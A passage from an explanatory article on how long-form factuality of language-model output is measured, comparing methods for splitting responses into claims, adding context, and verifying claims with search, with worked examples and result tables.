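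| Split | Claims | Score if the university is wrong | Score if the year is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| FActScore's prompt | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Russell-based examples | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| By hand | 12 | 83% | 83% |

FActScore's prompt and the Russell-based one each produce nine coherent claims, so both get a DecompScore of 9 for this sentence. FActScore's prompt adds one detail at a time, first claiming that Nash earned the degrees, then that he earned them from Carnegie, then that he earned them from Carnegie in 1948. The university appears in three claims about his degrees and the year in only one. The Russell-based prompt repeats the year instead. A detail therefore carries more weight just because the splitter repeats it, and FActScore doesn't correct for this, since it assumes every claim matters equally.

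Huang objects that a splitter could get a very high DecompScore by paraphrasing the same fact over and over. *DecMetrics* replaces the single count with three scores, each calculated with an entailment model. Completeness is the probability that the claims, joined together, entail the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. The third score, semantic entropy, is meant to detect repetition. It puts two claims in the same group if either entails the other, and then computes

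−Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of the claims that fall in group C.

In the five-claim split of the Lyon sentence, "born in Lyon" and "born in 1950" both entail "was born", so these three form one group, and the two claims about studying form another. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 for the two-claim split, 1.10 for the three-claim split and 0.67 for the five-claim split. DecompScore would give 2, 3 and 5. The three-claim split has the highest entropy, and most readers would probably choose it too. Entropy still rises whenever a splitter finds another independent piece, so dividing a full birth date into day, month and year would raise it again.

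### Splitting to the limit and holding back

Some prompts ask the splitter to split a text as much as possible. The prompt used by Bouchard and colleagues is more moderate and asks for a single independent fact in each piece, normally in the form "subject + verb + object". Its examples don't quite follow this rule. One splits a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims, including that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Wanner and colleagues split the same sentence into 13 claims, only one of which gives his role. If Collins had flown on Apollo 11 in another role, the first list would score 63% and the second 92%.

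Other instructions limit how finely a text is split. The guidelines for checking WiCE's splits, for instance, included an example of a subclaim that could be divided further and told annotators to ignore the problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) asks for minimal units, but its prompt also requires the model to list the relations that give the sentence its meaning, such as cause, time order or attribution to a speaker, and preserve them in the claims.

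Such a safeguard exists because atomicity and completeness can conflict. Suppose a text states that a bridge closed because of a flood. Splitting this into "the bridge closed" and "there was a flood" gives two small claims but loses the cause, which may be the part that is wrong. Keeping "because of a flood" in the claim about the bridge preserves the cause but makes the claim larger. The Russell-based method can avoid the conflict by making the relation a separate claim. It does this for time order in one of its examples, where a man's Air Force service came after his graduation. But the method also produces claims that nobody needs to check, such as the one, among its 13 claims about Collins, that he was born before he took part in the Apollo 11 mission.

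### How good are current splitters?

Recent models rarely distort a text when they split it. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses about biographies, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Only one claim (0.2%) misrepresented the response. Another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but impossible to understand without the surrounding text, and the model missed three claims. The sample is small and two of the paper's authors did the checking, but splitting errors this rare would have little effect on a score. The check covered coherence and completeness but not whether the claims were the right size or overlapped, so the three nested claims about Collins would have passed.

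FActScore's splitting does less well in a check that covers overlap between claims. In a study by Magomere and colleagues, three of the researchers labelled splits of 25 responses without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's prompt, run on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as complete as the best alternatives, but almost all of its lists contained redundant claims. It also produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Some of this may be due to the model, since Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but FActScore's worked examples also demonstrate nested claims.

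Another way to test a splitter is to compare its claims with claims that people wrote. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, a study of whether models cite the right moments in videos. On 635 sentences, the best splitter, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100 when it worked one sentence at a time and resolved pronouns in a separate step. Splitting and resolving pronouns in a single step lowered F1 to 78.8.

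The 81.8 measures shared words, so it is a poor guide to whether the machine's claims are the same size as the person's. The method pairs each machine claim with the human claim that shares the most words with it, does the same in the other direction, and combines the two averages. Suppose a person splits the Lyon sentence into two claims, "She was born in Lyon in 1950" and "She studied physics". Against this list, the three-claim machine split would score 90 and the five-claim split would score 86. Both scores are above the best result in the study, although both splits are finer than the person's. A machine that produced claims of the same size as the person's but worded them differently would lose points.

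*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) allows for differences in wording by comparing numerical representations of the claims' meaning instead of their words. This raises measured agreement by 15 to 32 percentage points on its three test sets. It also deliberately lets several machine claims match the same reference claim, so that a splitter isn't penalised for turning two reference claims into five valid ones.

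### No agreed size for a claim

None of this work establishes a correct size for a claim. Each of the newer methods needs a rule for when to stop splitting, and the rules differ.

Huang uses a language model to set how finely a text is split. To create training data, Qwen3-32B repeatedly split summaries of Wikipedia articles until it returned each piece whole, and Huang discarded the few summaries that hadn't settled after ten rounds. On this approach, a claim is atomic when one particular model no longer divides it. Huang then trained small models to split text, using the three *DecMetrics* scores as the reward. The largest of them, with 0.78 billion parameters, scored 93.7% for completeness and 99.0% for correctness, compared with 95.7% and 94.8% for the much larger Qwen3-32B. The test was undemanding, since the benchmark averaged only 1.5 claims per text after Huang had filtered out flawed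 and overlapping examples.

Tran and colleagues use grammar instead. Their software splits a claim if it joins two clauses that each have their own subject and verb, or if it contains an adverbial clause or a relative clause with its own subject. On 200 claims checked by hand, the rule raised false alarms in 4%, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "because". The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it allows much larger claims than Russell's definition. It does not split "Paris and Berlin", so it would also leave "Babbage was a mathematician, philosopher and food critic" as one claim. Taken literally, it would even leave the whole Lyon sentence intact, because "studied" has no subject of its own. In the paper's own example, the language model divides a sentence of this form, about Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize, before the software checks it.

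Magomere and colleagues treat the right claim size as whatever the verifier handles best, so it can change with the verifier. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate splits from a much larger model, then rewarded it for correct formatting, accurate verdicts from the verifier and meeting a checklist of quality criteria. The checklist affected claim size. When they trained the model without the imitation stage or the checklist, rewarding only format and the verifier's results, it split text more coarsely. With the better of the two verifier rewards, the number of claims per sentence fell from 2.0 to 1.5 on biographies by PerplexityAI.

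The same study shows that splitting methods produce very different numbers of claims. For single sentences from ChatGPT's biographies, the trained splitter produced an average of 2.4 claims, an earlier system that learns when to split produced 1.6, and FActScore's prompt, run on Llama 3.1 8B, produced 11.1. Min and colleagues had counted 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, using the same prompt with InstructGPT and human corrections. The two samples of sentences differ, but probably not by enough to explain a figure two and a half times as large. To fix the size of a claim, an evaluator therefore has to specify both the prompt and the model that does the splitting.

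## Which statements can be checked, and what context must each one carry?

Biographies suit claim-level scoring partly because almost every sentence in them states a fact. Answers to everyday questions also contain advice, opinions, hypotheticals and anecdotes, and a splitter that processes everything turns these into claims too. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found many such claims in the output of SAFE (Wei et al., 2024). SAFE uses FActScore's splitting prompt almost unchanged, then rewrites vague references and checks the claims with Google Search. The claims it extracted included "I am 1000% better", "My grandpa assembled a TV", "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes".

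Advice and trivial truths can distort a score in either direction. Suppose an answer contains ten factual claims, nine of them supported, and five pieces of advice. A search is unlikely to find support for the advice, so scoring it as fact would probably lower the answer's factual precision from 90% to 60%. If the five extra claims are instead trivial truths like "3.2 is a number", precision rises to 93%.

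The number of checkable claims per sentence depends on the task. In text written by GPT-4, Song and colleagues counted an average of 2.08 per sentence in biographies, 1.71 in plain-language explanations, 0.92 in replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, and 0.03 in short stories.

### VeriScore

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as describing a single event or state, together with details such as time and place that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is one such claim, but FActScore would split it into at least three. VeriScore's claims are therefore longer, averaging 12 words in a sample from GPT-4's explanations, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims about people.

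VeriScore uses a language model to extract claims from a response one sentence at a time. The model's input also includes up to three preceding sentences, the following sentence, and the user's question if there was one. The model uses this context to replace pronouns with names, but extracts claims only from the current sentence. If that sentence contains only advice, fiction or opinion, it extracts nothing. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a second model marks the claim as supported only if the results support every part of it, so a single wrong year makes the whole claim fail. The final score, F1@K, combines factual precision with the number of supported claims, counted up to a target K.

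To test the extraction, three annotators compared VeriScore's and SAFE's claims for 120 texts of eight kinds, including web pages, stories, Wikipedia articles and biographies. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments, and called 19 of those 26 close. But the test favoured VeriScore, because annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt aims for. To save time and money, Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's last step, which discards irrelevant claims. They report that this step discards verifiable claims too. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

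### Claimify

VeriScore finds, splits and clarifies claims with a single prompt. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a method that divides this work into three stages.

In the selection stage, a language model screens each sentence for checkable content, using the question and up to five sentences on either side as context. It can keep the sentence, drop it, or rewrite it without the uncheckable part. For example, in a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it removes "mind blowing" and keeps the figure.

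Claimify's disambiguation stage looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. One answer listed "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018". Taniguchi may have made the announcement or designed the project. The model chooses a reading only if most readers would probably agree on it, given the context. Otherwise Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, not even the clear parts. Between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences received this label, depending on the model.

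The last stage splits the sentence into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Other researchers have since adopted parts of this design, including Magomere and colleagues, whose splitting prompt also tells the model to drop uncheckable content and to stop when it can't resolve an ambiguity.

Metropolitansky and Larson measure whether the text entails each claim, whether the claims capture what is checkable in the text, and whether each claim includes enough context. They leave out atomicity because there is no clear point at which to stop splitting a claim.

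For the second measure, a model breaks each sentence into small elements, labels each one as checkable or not, and looks for it among the claims. The results below are percentages for long answers by Microsoft Copilot, and every method used GPT-4o.

| Method | Claims that the text entails | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
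| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 |

SAFE captures most of the checkable content but also most of the uncheckable content. VeriScore excludes nearly all the uncheckable content but misses 44% of the checkable content. Claimify does well on both, in large part because of its selection stage. Without that stage, its macro F1, which combines the scores for checkable and uncheckable content, fell from 83.7 to 54.4.

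However, Claimify's lead over VeriScore depends heavily on the model. On the same combined score, VeriScore trailed by 21 points with GPT-4o but by only 0.1 points with Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3. The comparison also excluded ambiguous sentences that Claimify had left unresolved, so the 87.6% doesn't account for the information lost by omitting them.

### What a filter leaves unchecked

Using GPT-4o, VeriScore extracted claims from 40% of Copilot's sentences, although human annotators found something checkable in 63%. Suppose an answer has 20 checkable claims, four of them false, and VeriScore extracts only 11. If it drops true and false claims at the same rate, the score stays near 80%, but about two of the four errors are missed. If it tends to drop vague or complicated claims, and these are more often false, only one error might remain, and the score would rise to 91%. Readers can't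 tell from the score which has happened, because it is calculated without the dropped claims.

Some researchers accept missed claims to save money. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, filters out rhetorical questions, speculation and remarks that can't be verified. It extracts claims with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had an F1 of 0.707 on a test where GPT-5-mini reached 0.915. Qwen3-4B scored lower mainly because it missed claims. Its reported precision was 0.889, which together with its F1 implies that it found roughly six claims in ten.

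People also disagree about what is checkable. Three annotators familiar with language processing labelled Copilot's sentences for the Claimify study. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.44 in the first practice round and reached 0.72 after two rounds of discussion. Their guidelines excluded advice and anything speculative, such as a statement that AI "could lead to advancements in healthcare". These rules are reasonable for a measure of factual precision, but an answer can score highly even if its advice is bad, and the advice may matter more to the user than details such as dates.

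### Too little context and too much

Suppose a biography of the German novelist Günter Grass mentions the Nobel Prize in Literature and continues, "He won the award in 1998." Grass actually won in 1999. But outside the biography, the sentence is true of any man who won an award in 1998, including José Saramago, who won the same prize that year. A verifier that searches the web could easily accept it. FActScore is less exposed to this error because it searches only the subject's own Wikipedia page. In a conversation, the missing context may lie outside the response. *WildClaims* (2025), a study of real chatbot conversations, gives the example "It was released in 2010", where only the conversation shows that "it" is the first iPad.

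"Günter Grass won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1998" can be checked, and it correctly fails. A rewriting step might expand it to "Günter Grass, the German novelist who was born in Danzig and wrote *The Tin Drum*, won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1998." The expanded sentence contains several claims but receives a single verdict. If a biography gives the right year for the prize but the wrong birthplace, the prize claim still fails. If the rewriting step attaches the same description to all 20 claims in the biography, one wrong birthplace lowers the score from 95% to zero.

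*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two criteria for how much context a claim should carry. The first, decontextuality, requires that the claim mean the same on its own as it did in the text. Replacing a pronoun with a name may not be enough. In the paper's example, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim "Ann Jansson won a medal" looks true because an athlete of the same name did win one.

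The second criterion, minimality, decides between the possible additions. Among the versions of a claim that are clear on their own, the chosen one should be the version that the most documents fully support. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than a version with her date of birth, since fewer documents mention the date. A claim that meets both criteria is a molecular fact. To produce one, GPT-4 Turbo first determines from its internal knowledge whether several people or things share the subject's name, and picks a type of detail that distinguishes them, such as profession. It then adds that detail to the claim.

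Gunjal and Durrett first measured how often extra context does harm. They expanded 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers with two existing kinds of prompt. Where an expanded claim contained more than one fact, they generated an article that supported the original claim but left one of the additions unsupported. A verifier accepted the original claim and rejected the expanded one in 3.9% of all cases with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with a simpler prompt. Some of the additions were necessary, as when "all taxes must be paid by April 15" became a claim about the US. After they removed such cases by hand, the harmful ones made up 1.7% and 9.6%.

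They then tested 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, since models sometimes merge two such people into one. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a page about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small claim | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
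| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular fact | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| Simpler prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

Any added context helped, and the simpler prompt produced the most correct verdicts. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, though the verifier still accepted about six in ten of them. The case for molecular facts also relies on a manual check of only 25 claims, in which the method gave 52% the right amount of context, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simpler one. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the method resolves ambiguities from the model's memory instead of the text, and so may introduce errors.

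They also doubt that people can judge by reading whether a claim has enough context. "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but if he was talking about electric vehicles, a search might find him opposing regulation of AI and lead the verifier to reject an accurate claim. Readers might think "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" needs the court's name, although only one court fits. They therefore have a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence and reaches a verdict on both versions. If the verdicts differ, the original lacked context that affected the result.

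The extraction methods differ little on this test. The extra context changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13% of claims for Claimify, VeriScore and SAFE. Some of the remaining omissions are hard to fix. Claimify can flag "next year" as ambiguous, but "the unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous phrase, and it can't be checked without a date. Excluding every undated sentence would leave little to score.

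### Judging the small claim in context

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) notes that splitting and adding context work against each other, because splitting isolates a fact and adding context puts more information around it. The method therefore keeps both versions of each claim. The verifier sees the version with context but judges only the small claim. In the Grass example, the long description would identify "he" and the award, and an error about Danzig would not count against the claim about the prize. The experiments also showed that a text's score depends on how an evaluator combines splitting, added context and verification.

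DnDScore needs an accurate description of the person and a verifier that can use it to find the right person but ignore it when judging the claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson ran DnDScore's extraction prompt on the Copilot answers, the answers entailed only 89.1% of the extracted claims, the lowest figure of the four extraction methods they tested. They didn't test DnDScore's verification step, which is more original than its extraction step.

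### Missing conditions and missing links

Extracted claims can lack other context besides clear names. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers for *VeriFact* and found 12.7% of them incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition or a source, 38% contained an ambiguous term, and 6% had lost one side of a comparison. One chatbot answer included the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the possible drop but left out the condition about demand.

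About 1.2 other claims per answer were missing entirely, usually because the splitter dropped a causal or temporal link between two facts, as in the earlier example of the bridge and the flood.

VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's extraction. Three language models look for incomplete claims and for passages in the answer that express a cause, condition or time order but aren't covered by any claim. If any of the three reports a problem, a model rewrites the incomplete claim or writes a new one for the uncovered passage. Together, the three models caught 89% of the incomplete claims that human annotators had marked and 85% of the missing ones. They also raised many false alarms, which Liu and colleagues consider harmless because rewriting a complete claim should leave it correct.

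On answers chosen because SAFE handled them badly, the repair step reduced the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% to 22.5%. The comparison flatters VeriFact somewhat, since GPT-4o judged completeness with the same prompt that it uses as one of VeriFact's three detectors. A comparison with claims that people had written or corrected is more convincing. VeriFact's claims covered 87.1% of these, against 77.5% for SAFE and 78.7% for the best other method. (The same paper introduces FactRBench, a benchmark that also measures recall.)

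Incomplete claims tend to make a text look more accurate than it is. When annotators completed such claims by hand, 24.9% of the verdicts changed, leaving far fewer claims supported and more contradicted. If a quarter of the verdicts on the 12.7% in the first sample also changed, about 3% of all verdicts would be different, enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

### The conflict that remains

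A claim needs enough detail for a verifier to find the right evidence, but every added detail is one more thing that could be wrong. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid this trade-off by storing each claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", qualified by "2026" and "excluding overseas departments". The verifier sees the whole claim but marks which part is wrong, and each part counts as one unit. If only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2/3, whereas VeriScore would give it 0.

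On 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 points on average, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Scoring each claim as a whole increased TriQua's error to 9.2 points. The gains are small, and the human scores came from counting small claims, which favours a method that also counts small units. TriQua's claims were slightly less likely than VeriScore's to be clear on their own, although VeriScore sometimes made its claims clear by adding information that wasn't in the text.

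*ElementCheck* (2026) checks the details of a sentence against evidence before writing any claim. A model then writes one self-contained claim about whatever is still unverified. If several details remain, the model is instructed to prioritize the most important, so the others may go unchecked.

None of these formats settles how much an error should count when the wrong detail also identifies the subject. Suppose a text reads, "Günter Grass was Swiss. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1999." The first sentence is false and the second is true. If the second sentence becomes "Günter Grass, who was Swiss, won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1999", both claims fail and the text scores 0%. DnDScore's verifier should accept the small claim about the prize, for a score of 50%. TriQua counts the year as a separate unit, which gives 67%.

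## How far can the verdict on each claim be trusted?

Even a well-formed claim can get the wrong verdict. The search may miss evidence, the source may not cover the point, sources may conflict, or the verifier may misread the evidence.

### Where verdicts go wrong

FActScore can miss evidence because it checks claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of Lanny Flaherty that included the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page confirms this, but Flaherty's doesn't mention it, so FActScore marks the true claim as unsupported.

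A web search covers more sources, but many systems show the verifier only the short search-result snippets. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets contained scattered growth figures, mostly for other years, and its verifier judged the evidence insufficient. The full web pages listed yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015. A verifier with access to those pages correctly rejected the claim, but on the weak ground that growth had varied from year to year. "27% annually" would normally mean an average, and the average implied by those sales is about 37%.

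Sometimes the search finds plenty of pages and none of them settles the question. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Annotators had an average of 9.4 web pages per claim, all from vetted domains, and only two claims had no pages at all. They still couldn't settle 29.2% of the claims. (The search excluded PDF files, which may have held some of the answers.)

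Direct conflict between sources seems to be less common. Annotators of FaStFact's benchmark reported it for 1.3% of claims. Some apparent conflicts arise because the sources were written at different times. A page from last year may correctly name a different chief executive from one published today. Answers to 46% of the Japanese questions could change over time, so Niwa and colleagues attached a date to every label.

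The verifier can also misjudge a claim when it has the right passage. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer to the verifier's input, the share of claims that LLM-jp-4, a small open Japanese model, marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. Its instructions were to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but it apparently treated the answer as evidence. The rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. DnDScore also gives the verifier extra context, so it may run a similar risk with weak verifiers.

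People also make mistakes when judging claims. Song and colleagues looked at nine claims on which their annotators had disagreed. In some cases, an annotator had misread a name or overlooked evidence that supported the claim only indirectly. In others, the claim was long and complicated, or its wording differed slightly from the evidence, as with "can" and "could".

### What "not supported" means

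A "not supported" label means that the verifier did not find adequate support in the evidence it had, so the claim may still be true. In FaStFact's benchmark, 18.5% of all claims were not supported, but only 8.1% of all claims were refuted by the evidence. For most of the other unsupported claims, annotators found too little evidence either way. Refuted claims made up about 64% of the unsupported claims in biographies, but only 16% in a set of general answers, advice and essays. A low score is therefore better evidence of errors in a biography than in an essay.

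As with LLMpedia's articles, using only two labels would hide the undecided claims in the Japanese benchmark. Excluding claims that were impossible to evaluate, such as opinions, the evidence supported 53% of the claims, refuted 14% and left 32% undecided. If every undecided claim were true, 86% of the claims would be true, not 53%. Among the claims the evidence settled, 79% were correct.

A third label, "contradicted", separates claims that need correcting from claims that need more research. HallDetect, which checks a text against a supplied document, makes this distinction with an entailment model. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, define the score of a claim as

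(highest probability that any passage supports it) − (highest probability that any passage contradicts it).

A score near 1 means clear support, a score near −1 means clear contradiction, and a score near 0 usually means that the document doesn't address the claim.

HallDetect then flags the whole response if any claim scores zero or less. Oukelmoun and colleagues argue that one false statement can invalidate a document, so they want a single contradicted claim to be enough to flag it. But the rule can also flag a response for a claim that the source doesn't mention. If the probabilities of support and contradiction are 2% and 3%, the claim scores −0.01 and the response is flagged. On a set of news summaries, HallDetect caught at least 96% of the unfaithful ones, but between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful.

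Extra labels can also make annotation less consistent. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark of claims by language models, initially had a "neutral" label for ambiguous or irrelevant information. This label caused most of the disagreements between annotators, and the model that labelled claims automatically rarely used it, so the final version has only two labels. "Contradicted" is a narrower category than "neutral", which covered two unrelated problems.

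### SAFE: repeated searches for every claim

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) splits a response into claims, clarifies them, discards the irrelevant ones and checks the rest with Google Search. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five queries by default, it decides whether the results support the claim.

For a response with N sentences and M claims, SAFE makes about N + (3 + q)M calls to the language model, where q is the number of searches per claim. With 20 sentences, 60 claims and five searches per claim, that is 500 calls and 300 searches. FActScore would need 80 calls and no web searches. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE cost $0.49 and took nearly 29 minutes per response when it checked the claims one after another.

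SAFE is about 20 times cheaper than human annotators, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, which also reports that SAFE agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. They described this performance as "superhuman" in their paper. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a real fact-checker.

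The figures give some support to this objection. If SAFE was right in 76% of all the disagreements, then the annotators were wrong on at least 21% of the facts and SAFE on at least 7%. These are minimums because the check did not cover facts on which SAFE and the annotators agreed. Annotators with that error rate are not a demanding standard. However, some of their apparent mistakes may be true facts that they marked as unsupported because Wikipedia leaves them out. Wei and colleagues took the human labels from the FActScore study, whose annotators checked facts against Wikipedia.

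Zhao and colleagues removed this handicap by giving three annotators full access to the web. On 786 facts from biographies, SAFE agreed with the majority of the annotators 84.5% of the time and FActScore 70.0%. The team's own method, BAFE, did best, at 89.3%. It checks a Wikipedia page first, makes a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim, and cost $0.07 per response. The team found that SAFE's five searches often returned the same results, and they suspect that the extra text sometimes misled the verifier.

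### FaStFact: fewer searches, longer evidence

FaStFact reduces the number of model calls and searches. It gives the language model a long chunk of the response, or the whole response, instead of one sentence at a time. The model lists the checkable claims and immediately labels each one from memory, using either a definite label ("supported", "non-supported" or "irrelevant") or a tentative one, such as "likely supported" or "unsure". FaStFact skips the search for a claim only if the label is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability.

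For the other claims, FaStFact downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, compared with 24 for a search snippet. It selects the passages most relevant to the claim, and a verifier decides whether these passages support the claim, refute it, conflict with each other or provide too little evidence. The verifier can also reject the claim as uncheckable.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 400 responses from four models. The scores below are a variant of F1@K.

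| Method | Score | Distance from human score | Tokens used per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | – | – |
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |

The savings are large, but the accuracy comparison is biased towards FaStFact. Annotators produced the human labels by correcting FaStFact's own output, so the labels probably resemble its claims more than SAFE's. The gap of 0.012 is also small partly because errors cancel out. FaStFact scored the biographies at 0.677, against a human score of 0.522, but it scored the set of general answers, advice and essays at 0.774, against 0.889.

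FaStFact's verdicts on individual claims matched the annotators' 92.9% of the time overall and 87.5% of the time for biographies, counting all kinds of "non-supported" as one label. Skipping the search for claims the verifier is confident about is risky, because a popular misconception among them would never be checked against a source. The risk is greatest when the verifier and the model that wrote the text learned the same mistake.

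### FactReasoner: weighing conflicting passages

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops FActScore's assumption that retrieved passages don't conflict. It treats each claim and passage as a statement that could be true or false. Claims start with a 0.5 probability of being true, and passages start with a high probability, such as 0.99, though this can be set lower for less reliable sources. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts a claim. FactReasoner combines these estimates into a new probability for the claim and counts the claim as supported if the result is above 0.5.

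Suppose one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight in favour of the claim is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the weight against it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 0.31. Allowing for the 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 0.32. In the paper's example, a third passage then contradicts the second. The third passage doesn't address the claim, but it makes the second less credible, so the claim's probability rises to 0.59 and the verdict changes to "supported".

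Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, using Llama 3.1 70B as the language model and passages from Wikipedia. The error column gives the average distance between the method's score for a biography and the human score.

| Method | Average score | Error | F1 on single claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.62 | – | – |
| FActScore's prompt | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
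| VeriScore's prompt | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| FactReasoner, using each claim's own passages | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| FactReasoner, using all passages for every claim | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| The same, with links between passages | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The improvement came from comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the biography, since a passage found for one claim can often confirm or refute another. When FactReasoner compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for that claim, it did worse than FActScore's simple prompt. The links between passages, which let it handle cases like the example above, made no difference because most of the linked passages agreed with each other. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the method resolves conflicts. It also doesn't show whether FActScore's prompt would improve as much if it received all the passages.

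A biography with 31 claims and three passages for each could require up to 31 × 93 = 2,883 of these comparisons, whereas FActScore's prompt needs only 31. Two pages that repeat the same mistake in different words can also count as two separate pieces of evidence.

### How accurate are newer verifiers?

Newer models still make many mistakes on difficult claims. Niwa and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and four small open models label claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". They measured macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

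| Evidence available to the verifier | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.49 |
| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.46–0.62 |

The models were about equally good at reading the right passage, but the small ones were much worse at finding it among several pages. A test that supplies only the right passage would not show this difference.

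All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supporting details, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. When Sonnet 5 received a longer extract from the right page, it was correct on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. Details outnumbered direct answers by about 2.5 to 1, so its overall accuracy of 75% mostly reflects the less important claims.

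Checking citations is similarly difficult. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a cited page supports a claim. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but the confidence intervals all overlapped. The benchmark is deliberately hard, since the cited page supported the claim in only 18.4% of cases.

### How wrong verdicts affect the total

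Suppose the source really supports a share p of a text's claims. The verifier accepts 90% of the supported claims and, by mistake, 15% of the unsupported ones. The reported share is then

0.9p + 0.15(1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.75p.

The table shows the result for three texts, along with how often each kind of verdict is right.

| True share | Reported share | Accepted claims that are supported | Rejected claims that are unsupported |
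|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37.5% | 72% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 98% | 49% |

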